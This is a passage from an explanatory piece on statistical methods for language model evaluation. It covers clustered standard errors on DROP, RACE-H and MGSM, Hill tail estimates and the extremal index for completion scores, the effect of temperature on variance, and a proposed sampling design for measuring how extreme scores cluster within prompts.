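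where $c$ runs over the clusters. The prompt-level formula for the Hill estimator has the same form. It replaces $s_i - \bar s$ with the log ratio minus $\hat\gamma$ for exceedances and with zero for all other scores, and it divides by $k^2$.

Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on benchmarks with related questions. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages.

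| Benchmark | Average questions per cluster | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |

When a question is answered repeatedly, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those averages. This does not work for the Hill estimator, because most prompts may have no exceedance, as in the running example, and therefore no estimate to average. The formula for prompts avoids this problem by adding up the prompts' contributions instead of averaging separate estimates.

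Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose that on true-or-false questions, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. With one answer per question, the variance of a question's score is 1/4 at either temperature. As we average over more answers per question, the variance falls towards 1/12 at the original temperature but stays at 1/4 at temperature zero, because randomness that averaging could have removed has become differences between questions. If we treat a correct answer as an exceedance, lowering the temperature to zero raises $\chi(u)$ from 2/3 to 1.

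Models being compared usually answer the same questions, and Miller advises analysing the difference on each question. For the Hill estimator, we can likewise subtract one model's contribution from the other's on each prompt before squaring. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of exceedances needed to detect a difference.

The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) has since made the correction for means easier. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters, including clusters of repeated answers to one question. Chandrahas cites a threefold increase in the standard error as a result for repeated sampling, but the figure comes from DROP, where questions were clustered by passage. Judging by the AIRBench counts, the increase for repeated answers could be smaller or much larger.

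### The missing measurement

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that reports an extremal index or a cluster-corrected Hill estimate for language model completions. Zhou cites Kwa et al., who had used the Hill estimator to measure the tails of two reward models (models that score completions during training) and judged them light. Angell et al. and Jones et al. worked with failure probabilities instead of the tail of a graded score.

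In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) drew 4.2 million completions of one story opening from a very small model and scored them by reading difficulty and by their probability under the model. This is close to the necessary data, because so many draws describe the distribution within a prompt in great detail, but a single prompt gives no information about clustering. They also capped the difficulty score at 15, partly because very rare, very high values slowed their sampling method, and the cap removes the part of the tail that a tail index describes.

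A first estimate of $\chi(u)$ would only require adding a second completion for each of the 30,000 prompts in Zhou's experiment and counting the prompts on which both completions exceed $u$. The table compares the expected count if $\chi(u)$ stays at 0.2 with the expected count if the completions are independent.

| Share of scores above $u$ | Both exceed $u$, if $\chi(u) = 0.2$ | Both exceed $u$, if independent |
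|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 75 |
| 1% | 60 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.03 |

Two completions per prompt would be enough to show whether scores still cluster in the top 0.1%. To learn about cluster sizes, the evaluator could draw 50 completions for each prompt in a random subset of a few thousand. The score should be continuous, with no limit near the observed values, and the temperature should match the intended use. The published data should include every score with its prompt and template, because readers cannot compute a Hill estimate or its error from a table of failure counts.
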